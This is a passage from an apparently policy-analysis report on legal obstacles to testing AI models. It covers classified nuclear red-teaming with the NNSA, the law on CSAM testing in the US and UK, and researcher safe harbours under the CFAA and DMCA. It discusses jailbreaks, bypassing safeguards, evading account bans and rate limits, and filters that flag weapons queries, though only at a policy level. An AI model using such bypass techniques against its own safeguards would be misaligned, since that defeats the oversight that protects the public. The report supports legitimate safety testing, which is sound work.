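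A set of 300 prompts with that mix would have had only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still get all 80 right almost half the time. Suppose the true false-positive rate were 1% and 100 in every million conversations were worrying. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Anthropic needs the second system and why "zero false positives" is weak evidence of how the classifier performs in use.

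Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. Anthropic's page still had no newer figures in late October 2026. A detection rate for real traffic would be hard to produce, since nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

The classifier also detects what a user seems to want, whether or not the model could provide it, so it can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the project security theatre. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

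The Progressive case partly answers Khlaaf, because the government thought Morland had written down secrets even though he was a journalist rather than a weapons scientist. But her objection exposes a gap, because Anthropic's account of the project does not report what the NNSA's testers got Claude to say in that year of red teaming. The NNSA can therefore judge how much useful information Claude could provide, but the public cannot. If Claude could provide none, the classifier guards against a danger that has not arisen. If it could provide a lot, a filter that misses one worrying prompt in twenty gives little protection by itself.

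### The break with Anthropic in 2026

On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Secretary also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". At the time, Claude was available across the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to Axios (2026, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*).

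A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). That review could cover the nuclear tests, although an agency that tests a model for dangers is not relying on it to do the agency's work. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

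The government kept some ties with Anthropic. Anthropic says the government still helped test Fable 5 before its June release, though perhaps not with nuclear questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved a deal for the National Security Agency to keep receiving the company's models. But a dispute over weapons and surveillance had put every Energy Department contract with the company under review, and a testing arrangement that depends on goodwill can end for reasons unrelated to testing.

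The NSA deal reportedly came about because intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on classified networks, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips. A chip shortage could also determine which models an agency tests with secret questions, because those tests require a secure computer that can run the model.

FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. The system is for a government programme on AI in science, not for testing companies' models, but it removes one obstacle to running large models on classified material. Developers release new models every few months, and the agency's head, Brandon Williams, said the government could not keep up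 if buying technology took five to seven years. He also called AI a "real challenge" and said the government could no longer set the pace.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The government has good reasons for keeping the questions and answers secret. In 1979, some 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one, and Warren took this as evidence that the information was harder to get than the magazine claimed. He also described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. One correct hint can save a weapons programme a lot of time. A graded set of model answers would contain many such hints, and nobody could make them secret again after a release.

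The arrangement with the NNSA also gives a company a better test of whether its model is dangerous in this field than an open arrangement could. The testers know which answers are right, and they can ask the direct questions that everyone else has to leave out.

A reader who learns that the NNSA tested a model has to take the result on trust, with no way to judge how likely the test was to catch a dangerous skill. Other developers can benefit from the classifier, because Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a classifier does not measure the knowledge in their own models, so each developer needs its own classified test.

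Which models get tested therefore depends on which companies cooperate and how many models the NNSA has time for. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so the NNSA could download and test the model without asking anyone, but it could not make other people who download the model run a classifier on it.

Some of this secrecy protects very little. The NNSA could disclose which models it tested, for how long, and whether it had versions without the usual refusals, without helping anyone build a bomb. Publishing the results is harder, because hostile states would learn which models give useful weapons advice. If the agency published only the clean results, they could infer which models had failed. It could avoid this by reporting on every model after a fixed delay, giving developers time to add safeguards.

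## Child sexual abuse images and the need for authorised testers

Making or possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in itself. An evaluator who tests whether an image model, a program that makes pictures from written requests, can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may therefore commit an offence if it does, however good their motive. By contrast, an honest evaluator who gets a nuclear secret out of a model has probably not broken the law until they pass it on.

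### What American law forbids

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law in the United States and in England and Wales. Three of its four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. US federal law and most states ban the creation and distribution of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Federal possession law covers AI images that depict an identifiable real child, are indistinguishable from images of a real child, or are obscene.

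In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which focused on obscene images. An image is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, and if it is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

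Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has written much of the legal analysis of this problem. Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that some AI-generated CSAM is protected speech and some is not. Evaluators can't rely on that protection, because they can't know before running a test whether the output will resemble a real child or whether a jury would call it obscene. Companies also face legal risk, because Section 230, the law that shields websites from many claims over what users post, gives no immunity from federal criminal law, as a speaker explains in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*.

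Section 2252A of the federal criminal code provides a narrow defence to possession. It protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it does not cover making one, and an evaluator who showed a model's output to a colleague for grading would lose the defence.

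The limit of two images is also too low for a useful test. To be 95% confident that a model produces an illegal image less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without one. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the evaluator could expect three illegal images in 3,000 attempts.

No federal defence specifically covers testing. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from online platforms, has federal authorisation to handle it. A company's promise not to sue researchers, the subject of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), would not help, because it can't bind prosecutors.

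### Indirect tests

Developers can lawfully test whether a model can depict children and, separately, whether it can depict nude adults. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to do both can also produce sexual images of children. Researchers call this ability to combine concepts compositionality.

Such a test works better as a warning than as a measurement. Many general-purpose image models can depict children, so any of them that can also depict nude adults would fail. The developer would still not know whether the model's safeguards block the combination, which it needs to know before release.

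A developer might try to remove one of the ingredients from the training data, but this may not work either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about her team's preliminary results. The team had removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

Researchers who build tools to detect dangerous models also rely on stand-ins, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the real material differently, so a tool that works on the stand-ins may fail on the real material. Most researchers cannot lawfully check whether it does.

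Some methods avoid producing images. Mai and colleagues describe one that feeds random noise through a model and classifies its internal activity, to detect add-ons specialised for making CSAM. This could help a website screen the models people upload, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't use it to find out whether users can get around the model's safeguards.

Thorn also works with partners who are legally allowed to store and review the material. Its engineers change a model, wait for the partner's feedback and then change it again, which is slower than testing the model themselves.

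### Evidence that the law deters testing

The evidence that the law deters testing is more direct here than for export controls. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming or research on particular models if it could, but that it does not because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". OpenAI's letter on export controls gives no comparable example of a named organisation forgoing work for legal reasons.

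Rust-Smith speaks for one nonprofit, and the law has not stopped all such testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed in 2024 to follow principles from Thorn that include such red teaming. None of the four has explained publicly how close its tests come to producing illegal material, perhaps because doing so could provide evidence of a crime.

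Companies may also avoid publishing their figures because they could look worse than a rival that had barely tested. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, an industry guide from July 2026, warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may mean only that a company tested more widely or detected more of them.

### American proposals for a defence

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour so that companies can red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute companies for such tests. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal anti-hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw a letter or an executive order at any time, and neither would bind state prosecutors.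 The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn thinks there would be too many to negotiate.

She renewed the call in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. According to the news digest Newser, she wrote in the New York Times that the government had protected security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and she asked Congress to hold immediate hearings. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her about the law but questions whether xAI wants safer models. A safe harbour removes an obstacle for companies that want to test their models, but it doesn't make other companies test theirs.

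Congress has not passed such a defence. Two bills address related problems:

- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police. It had passed the Senate and reached the House by 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).
- The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to remove abuse images from their training data. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) describes a voluntary framework with limited protection from liability.

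Neither would let anyone test whether a finished model can produce the images.

It is unclear whether any state has a testing defence. Mithani reports that some states, such as Arkansas, have an exception for adversarial testing in their possession laws, while Mai and colleagues list no state with an exemption. Even if Mithani is right, a state exception gives no protection from federal charges. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to adopt a safe harbour for good-faith work to prevent CSAM, but this would not protect testers from federal charges either. OpenAI also asks states to clarify liability for attempts. If a state did this without adding the safe harbour, testers could be worse off, because a test that the model refuses may still look like an attempt to make an illegal image.

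### The British scheme

In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI images as "pseudo-photographs", and a 2009 law covers drawings and other images that aren't realistic. The government decided that these offences were obstructing safety work. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister, said that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material. He does not explain which tests are blocked and which only carry legal risk.

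On 12 November 2025, the government proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already included a power to authorise tests for CSAM. The amendment extended that power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other child abuse material such as advice on grooming, so the scheme can cover chatbots as well as image models.

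The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing the images, but it does not itself authorise anyone. The defence covers acts done while testing whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material, or while investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose.

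In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes CSAM online, as possible testers. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says officials in the Home Office or another department could also qualify. Parliament must approve the regulations but does not vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum compares to a contractual or regulatory process.

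The Secretary of State would also supervise the testers. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, provide for its suspension or withdrawal, and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. They can also require testers to pay fees to cover the cost of approving and monitoring them. A minister told the House of Lords that the conditions would be "rigorous", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but the Act leaves the details to the regulations. It has no rules on how testers must store the images, who may look at them or when testers must destroy them.

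The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026. Mai and colleagues wrote in November that the government was still putting the defence into operation. There is no sign of finished regulations, and without them nobody can rely on the defence. A year after the announcement, British testers still face the same legal risk. Mai and colleagues did not generate, access or handle any illegal material for their paper.

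The scheme will allow testing but not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In a poll reported in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026), 78% of British adults said AI companies should have to test for harms before releasing their products.

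A British authorisation will also be no defence in an American court. A US developer could use authorised staff to run the test in Britain, but it would risk prosecution if it brought the images back to the United States to study them.

The European Union does not appear to have an equivalent. Member states have their own criminal laws, shaped by a 2011 EU directive. German law bans generating, possessing and distributing CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that merely providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk. A German developer would therefore have a strong reason to test a model but no clear permission to test it directly.

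### How broad an exception should be

An exception for anyone doing "research" would be easy to abuse. Mithani reports fears that offenders would pose as safety workers to make the images. Pfefferkorn would address this risk by limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make false claims easier to check, but it would exclude academics who want to test a model without its developer's consent.

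The images can also harm children even if no offender sees them. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that the images cause harm as soon as they exist, unlike synthetic content that causes harm only when people share it. Mai and colleagues regard each new image as a further violation of the victim. This argument is strongest when the image shows a real child, and a tester may not be able to rule out that possibility because some models were trained on photographs of real abuse.

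The argument is harder to apply to an image that resembles nobody and that a tester deletes at once. But *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that synthetic images can also normalise abuse and desensitise people with a sexual interest in children. Secure storage, prompt deletion and automated grading would reduce these harms, which depend on somebody viewing the images. Such measures would also spare testers the distress of looking at this material.

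The lack of an exception for testers also harms children, because offenders keep probing the models while the people trying to fix them hold back. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These figures show that the problem is growing, but they don't measure how much of it better testing would prevent. Offenders make many of the images with open-source models, which they can run on their own computers, and a developer can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

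The case for an exception is therefore strongest for models that a company still controls or has not yet released. A few vetted teams could do most of that testing, so researchers would not need a general right to make the images.

### Permission before a test or a defence after charges

The British Act contains both approaches. Besides the testing defence, it creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. A person charged has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

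An honest safety tester might well persuade a court of this, but only after being arrested and publicly charged with a child sex offence. The tester would bear the burden of proof, and the defence covers the tool but not any images it made. Few companies would ask an employee to take that risk, even if their lawyers expected to win.

An authorised tester knows before starting which acts are lawful and on what terms. The state can also inspect the tester's security before any images exist, whereas a court examines it only after something has gone wrong. But a minister chooses the testers and can exclude a critic of the government or of a large developer. Approval could also be too slow for models that change every few months, unless it covers a team's work in general rather than one model at a time.

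Authorisation does not help someone who produces an illegal image by accident, for example while testing whether a model makes adult nudity. No sensible scheme could require a licence for every test of an image model, so these evaluators would still need a legal defence. The American defence for possessing fewer than three images could be a starting point, if Congress extended it to cover making an image unintentionally.

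## Terms of service, anti-hacking law and independent researchers

Asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent almost certainly breaks the user's contract with the AI company, though it is not usually a crime in itself. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. Independent researchers are not exempt from this policy, and it prohibits many of the things they most want to test.

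### What a researcher without permission risks

The most likely penalty for breaking a developer's terms of service is a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, explains that the terms let developers end a researcher's access without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The researcher then has to stop any other project that uses the same model. Opening a new account can be difficult because the company may have blocked the researcher's email address and credit card.

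A company could also sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove a loss to win much money, and a few hundred prompts rarely cost a developer enough to justify a lawsuit. Anti-hacking law is more frightening because violations can lead to criminal penalties as well as civil claims.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access a person has. Companies and prosecutors used to argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had violated the Act. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that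 a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad reason.

On this reading, a customer who is allowed to use a system and sends it a forbidden prompt breaks the contract but not the anti-hacking law. But the Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical, such as a password, or can be a contract term.

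The risk increases once a company suspends the researcher, even though suspension is the mildest penalty. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had acted without authorisation by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a similar position, and any further testing could be a crime.

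A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, but the cost of investigating the incident counts towards that sum. Longpre and colleagues describe how OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking after the newspaper probed its models to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. Because the newspaper was suing OpenAI at the time, the accusation is weak evidence of how the company would treat a safety researcher.

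Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) creates a separate risk because it bars people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Companies can sue under it, and a wilful violation for profit can be a crime. It was unclear until 2024 whether a chatbot's safeguards count as such a measure.

### What seven companies allowed in 2024

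Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers in early 2024. They looked at whether each company had a legal safe harbour for researchers and how it treated users it accused of breaking the rules.

| Company | Legal safe harbour | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a user | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
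| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security only | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress testing on conditions | No | No | No |

The security safe harbours covered traditional problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, but not getting a model to write hate speech or bypass its own safeguards. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, but the authors still found the scope unclear. They had also emailed the company about research exemptions and received no reply.

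Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company had to trust that company's judgement.

The paper proposes that companies make two voluntary promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or section 1201 and waives any terms that would forbid their work. If someone else sues them, the company makes it known that they acted in good faith. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of whether they have met these conditions.

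A technical safe harbour protects researchers' access to their accounts. One version lets universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. In another, researchers register their plans in advance, and if the company's filters flag an account, staff check whether the prompts match the plan. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline such as 30 days.

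### Company policies since 2024

The companies were slow to take up these proposals. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators and that company policies often discouraged their work.

The bans on probing also remained. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbade users to get around rate limits or safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade users to bypass its models' safeguards to get harmful output unless Anthropic had authorised it. A researcher therefore needed permission to measure what either company's models could do without their refusals.

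Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-company comparison in 2026, so it is hard to say how many developers now protect independent research. The embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI began in the autumn do not help a doctoral student with an ordinary subscription.

Some company safe harbours also contain conditions that a critic could easily fail to meet. IBM (2025) protects research on security flaws if the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM's definition closely follows the Justice Department's but adds harm to the company. If harm includes bad publicity, a truthful report could leave the researcher unprotected.

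*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators as one way to make AI companies more transparent, but the recommendation does not by itself protect anyone.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but each part of the policy's definition of good-faith security research limits whom it protects.

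The researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. Most researchers have other motives too, such as finishing a thesis or winning a consulting contract. A sensible prosecutor would ignore these, but an unfriendly one could argue that they mean the access was not "solely" for good-faith work.

The flaw must be a "security flaw or vulnerability", which is the most important limit for AI testing because many harmful outputs are unrelated to breaking into anything.

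The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. This is easy when testing a model's answers in a private chat, but harder when the model can browse the web and run code, since it may reach a stranger's computer. Finally, the researcher must use the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of such systems or their users. The word "safety" appears only in this rule on how to use the results, so it does not widen the kind of flaw the researcher may look for.

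Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website, and a researcher with an ordinary customer account tests it in three ways.

| What the researcher gets the chatbot to do | Is it a security flaw? | Does the good-faith policy cover the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal another customer's balance | Yes | Probably |
| Give worse loan advice to people with foreign-sounding names | No | Probably not |
| Explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium | Arguable | Uncertain |

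The researcher types questions into the same box in all three tests. In the first, the chatbot exposes data it should protect, which is a conventional security failure. In the second, the chatbot gives discriminatory advice even though every part of the system may be working as the bank intended.

The third test depends on how the researcher got the answer. A researcher who used a trick to defeat the chatbot's safeguards could call the trick a vulnerability. But if the chatbot simply answered, the researcher has measured a dangerous capability without getting around any protection, and may not have found a security flaw. The policy therefore fits people who break safeguards better than people who measure dangerous capabilities.

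The second and third researchers have some other protection, since the charging policy also tells prosecutors not to charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms of service. *Van Buren* supports the same position. But the policy does not stop a company from suing.

In late 2024, the department was considering protection for people who report AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, listed the support for its AI safe harbour. It cited a senator's letter, researchers' papers and other recommendations, but no government policy on AI research.

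### Section 1201 and the decision of October 2024

Section 1201 has an exemption for good-faith security research and defines that research much as the Justice Department does. The researcher must either work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can meet the first condition. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the researcher needs the developer's permission even to look for an ordinary security flaw.

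Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant such exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to also cover research on sexual images, copyright infringement and other undesirable output. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for security researchers, asked in its memorandum *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) for protection of AI research "not limited to security or safety".

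The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Trade groups for app developers, film copy protection and other rights holders opposed the exemption. The groups responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover disc players and televisions that contain AI.

The opponents also argued that the researchers were blaming the wrong law. Researchers had complained about account bans, rate limits and filters that block certain prompts, but the opponents replied that none of these was clearly an access control protected by section 1201. A lawyer for one group of rights holders said at a hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

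The Register accepted most of this argument. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) calls the research socially important but finds that the restrictions on it come from terms of service, which the platforms enforce. An exemption would not have solved that problem. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the exemption's denial on 25 October.

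The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose post on the decision has Harley Geiger as a co-author, says the Office made clear that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

Geiger had represented the Hacking Policy Council in its meeting with the Office, so he had reason to present the result as a success. But he also described its limits in his post. The Office had said that section 1201 did not apply to these techniques, which is weaker than a formal exemption, and a court could disagree. Research that requires breaking encryption or copy protection is still risky unless its purpose is security.

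The decision also has no effect on the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be safe under copyright law and still have accessed a computer without authorisation.

### The rulemaking now under way

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes one for good-faith security research. On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which now needs a full hearing because opponents challenged it. The security research exemption will therefore probably be renewed.

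The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says the Office has grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. It does not say whether any of these classes covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

If AI researchers ask again for an exemption from section 1201, they will need better evidence than in 2024. They will have to identify a test that section 1201 itself prevents, perhaps one that involves decrypting a model stored on a phone or a car's computer. Showing that a company banned their accounts will not be enough. Even a successful petition would not help anyone before October 2027.

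### Evidence that researchers hold back

Companies have suspended users' accounts for this kind of work. Longpre and colleagues know of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot tell how many people lost their accounts or what they were testing. The case they describe concerned copyright. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed that its image model reproduced protected work.

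The paper also reports that some researchers say they respond by choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or by testing text rather than images. Others say they share sensitive findings only with a few close contacts, or wait until someone else has done similar work without trouble. If this is common, researchers are leaving out the direct probes.

These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The paper doesn't give the number of people involved or describe a standard question. The authors admit that their sample leaves out researchers who avoided the work altogether, including those deterred by legal uncertainty. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, people who help write a proposal for legal protection may be more worried about the law than most of their colleagues.

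Surveys of security researchers provide firmer figures, but on reporting security flaws rather than testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In a survey of about 400 researchers, published in 2016 through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so most of the worried researchers must have been reporting flaws anyway. Those who had gone public instead mainly complained of poor communication.

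The question also concerned what people do after finding a flaw. Researchers who are afraid to tell a company about one have already run the test, so the survey can't show how many people never started testing.

Research on social media offers a closer comparison. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. This is evidence that researchers abandoned work as well as worried about lawsuits, though it is self-reported. X had sued a research group that summer, but no AI developer is known to have sued an independent safety researcher.

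In 2021 the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had flagged a security flaw on a state website. Documented cases like this may frighten people who were at little risk. They don't show how often researchers receive threats, because nobody counts the reports that companies accept without complaint.

Published research shows that company terms have not stopped people from attacking models. Longpre and colleagues list many papers on ways around safeguards, some by their own co-authors, and say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Most of the work they know of used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama. Fear of suspension could explain this pattern, because a researcher who runs Llama on their own computer has no account to lose. There are also simpler explanations, which are that researchers liked OpenAI's models because millions of people used them, and that Llama gave them access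 that closed models did not.

A self-report cannot separate these explanations, because a researcher may not know whether they would have run a test under different rules. Someone who dropped a project because it was dull or expensive could also sincerely believe they dropped it over legal risk. A better study would compare published tests of OpenAI's models with tests of its rivals' models, before and after OpenAI widened its safe harbour in early 2024. If legal fear mattered much, research on OpenAI's models should have grown faster than research on its rivals' models, especially on the newly protected topics. The comparison would still be rough, because OpenAI's popularity was changing too.

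Many of the strongest statements also come from a small group of advocates. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The three also led the seven-company study, and two of them represented academic researchers before the Copyright Office. Casey Ellis, a security entrepreneur quoted in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024), says that people have often used the DMCA against security researchers and created a chilling effect, but he gives no figures. These advocates know the field well, but their statements are not independent measurements.

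Some of the fear may also have little to do with law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the 2024 paper, Longpre suggests that researchers may worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test. A promise not to sue would not remove that worry.

### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise intended to replace the many different ones companies make. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action and waive some of its terms. The organisation also agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

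HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers tests of a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards, as well as security flaws. The researcher who found biased loan advice would have a much better claim to protection under it than under the Justice Department's policy. The AI company also can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, or withdraw the protection after the work is done. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to look to common research practice.

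Only HackerOne's customers can adopt the framework, and each has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the framework doesn't expand what a programme allows people to test, so a company could adopt it and still exclude its most capable model.

The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the bank's chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, the bank cannot make the promise for OpenAI, which could still object that the researcher had used its model to produce forbidden output. The commitments that Help Net Security describes also do not include keeping a researcher's account open, so they provide more of Longpre's legal safe harbour than of his technical one.

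HackerOne also has an interest in the framework's success, since it earns money by connecting companies with outside testers and had supported the failed petition to the Copyright Office. That interest does not make the promise less useful to the researchers it covers.

### Would a broad promise protect criminals?

Developers have a serious reason to forbid these tests. Their filters can detect that an account keeps asking for weapons instructions but not why, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher as easily as anyone else.

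Suppose 1,000 accounts trigger a weapons filter in a month, and 20 of them belong to honest researchers. If 100 of the other users also claim to be doing research, five in six of those claims are false. A company that left all 120 accounts open while it checked them would give 100 possible attackers more time.

This is a strong argument against letting people excuse themselves after a filter has caught them. It is weaker against advance registration, since an attacker would first have to persuade a university or nonprofit to vouch for them. But registration excludes people without such connections, who may include some of the best testers.

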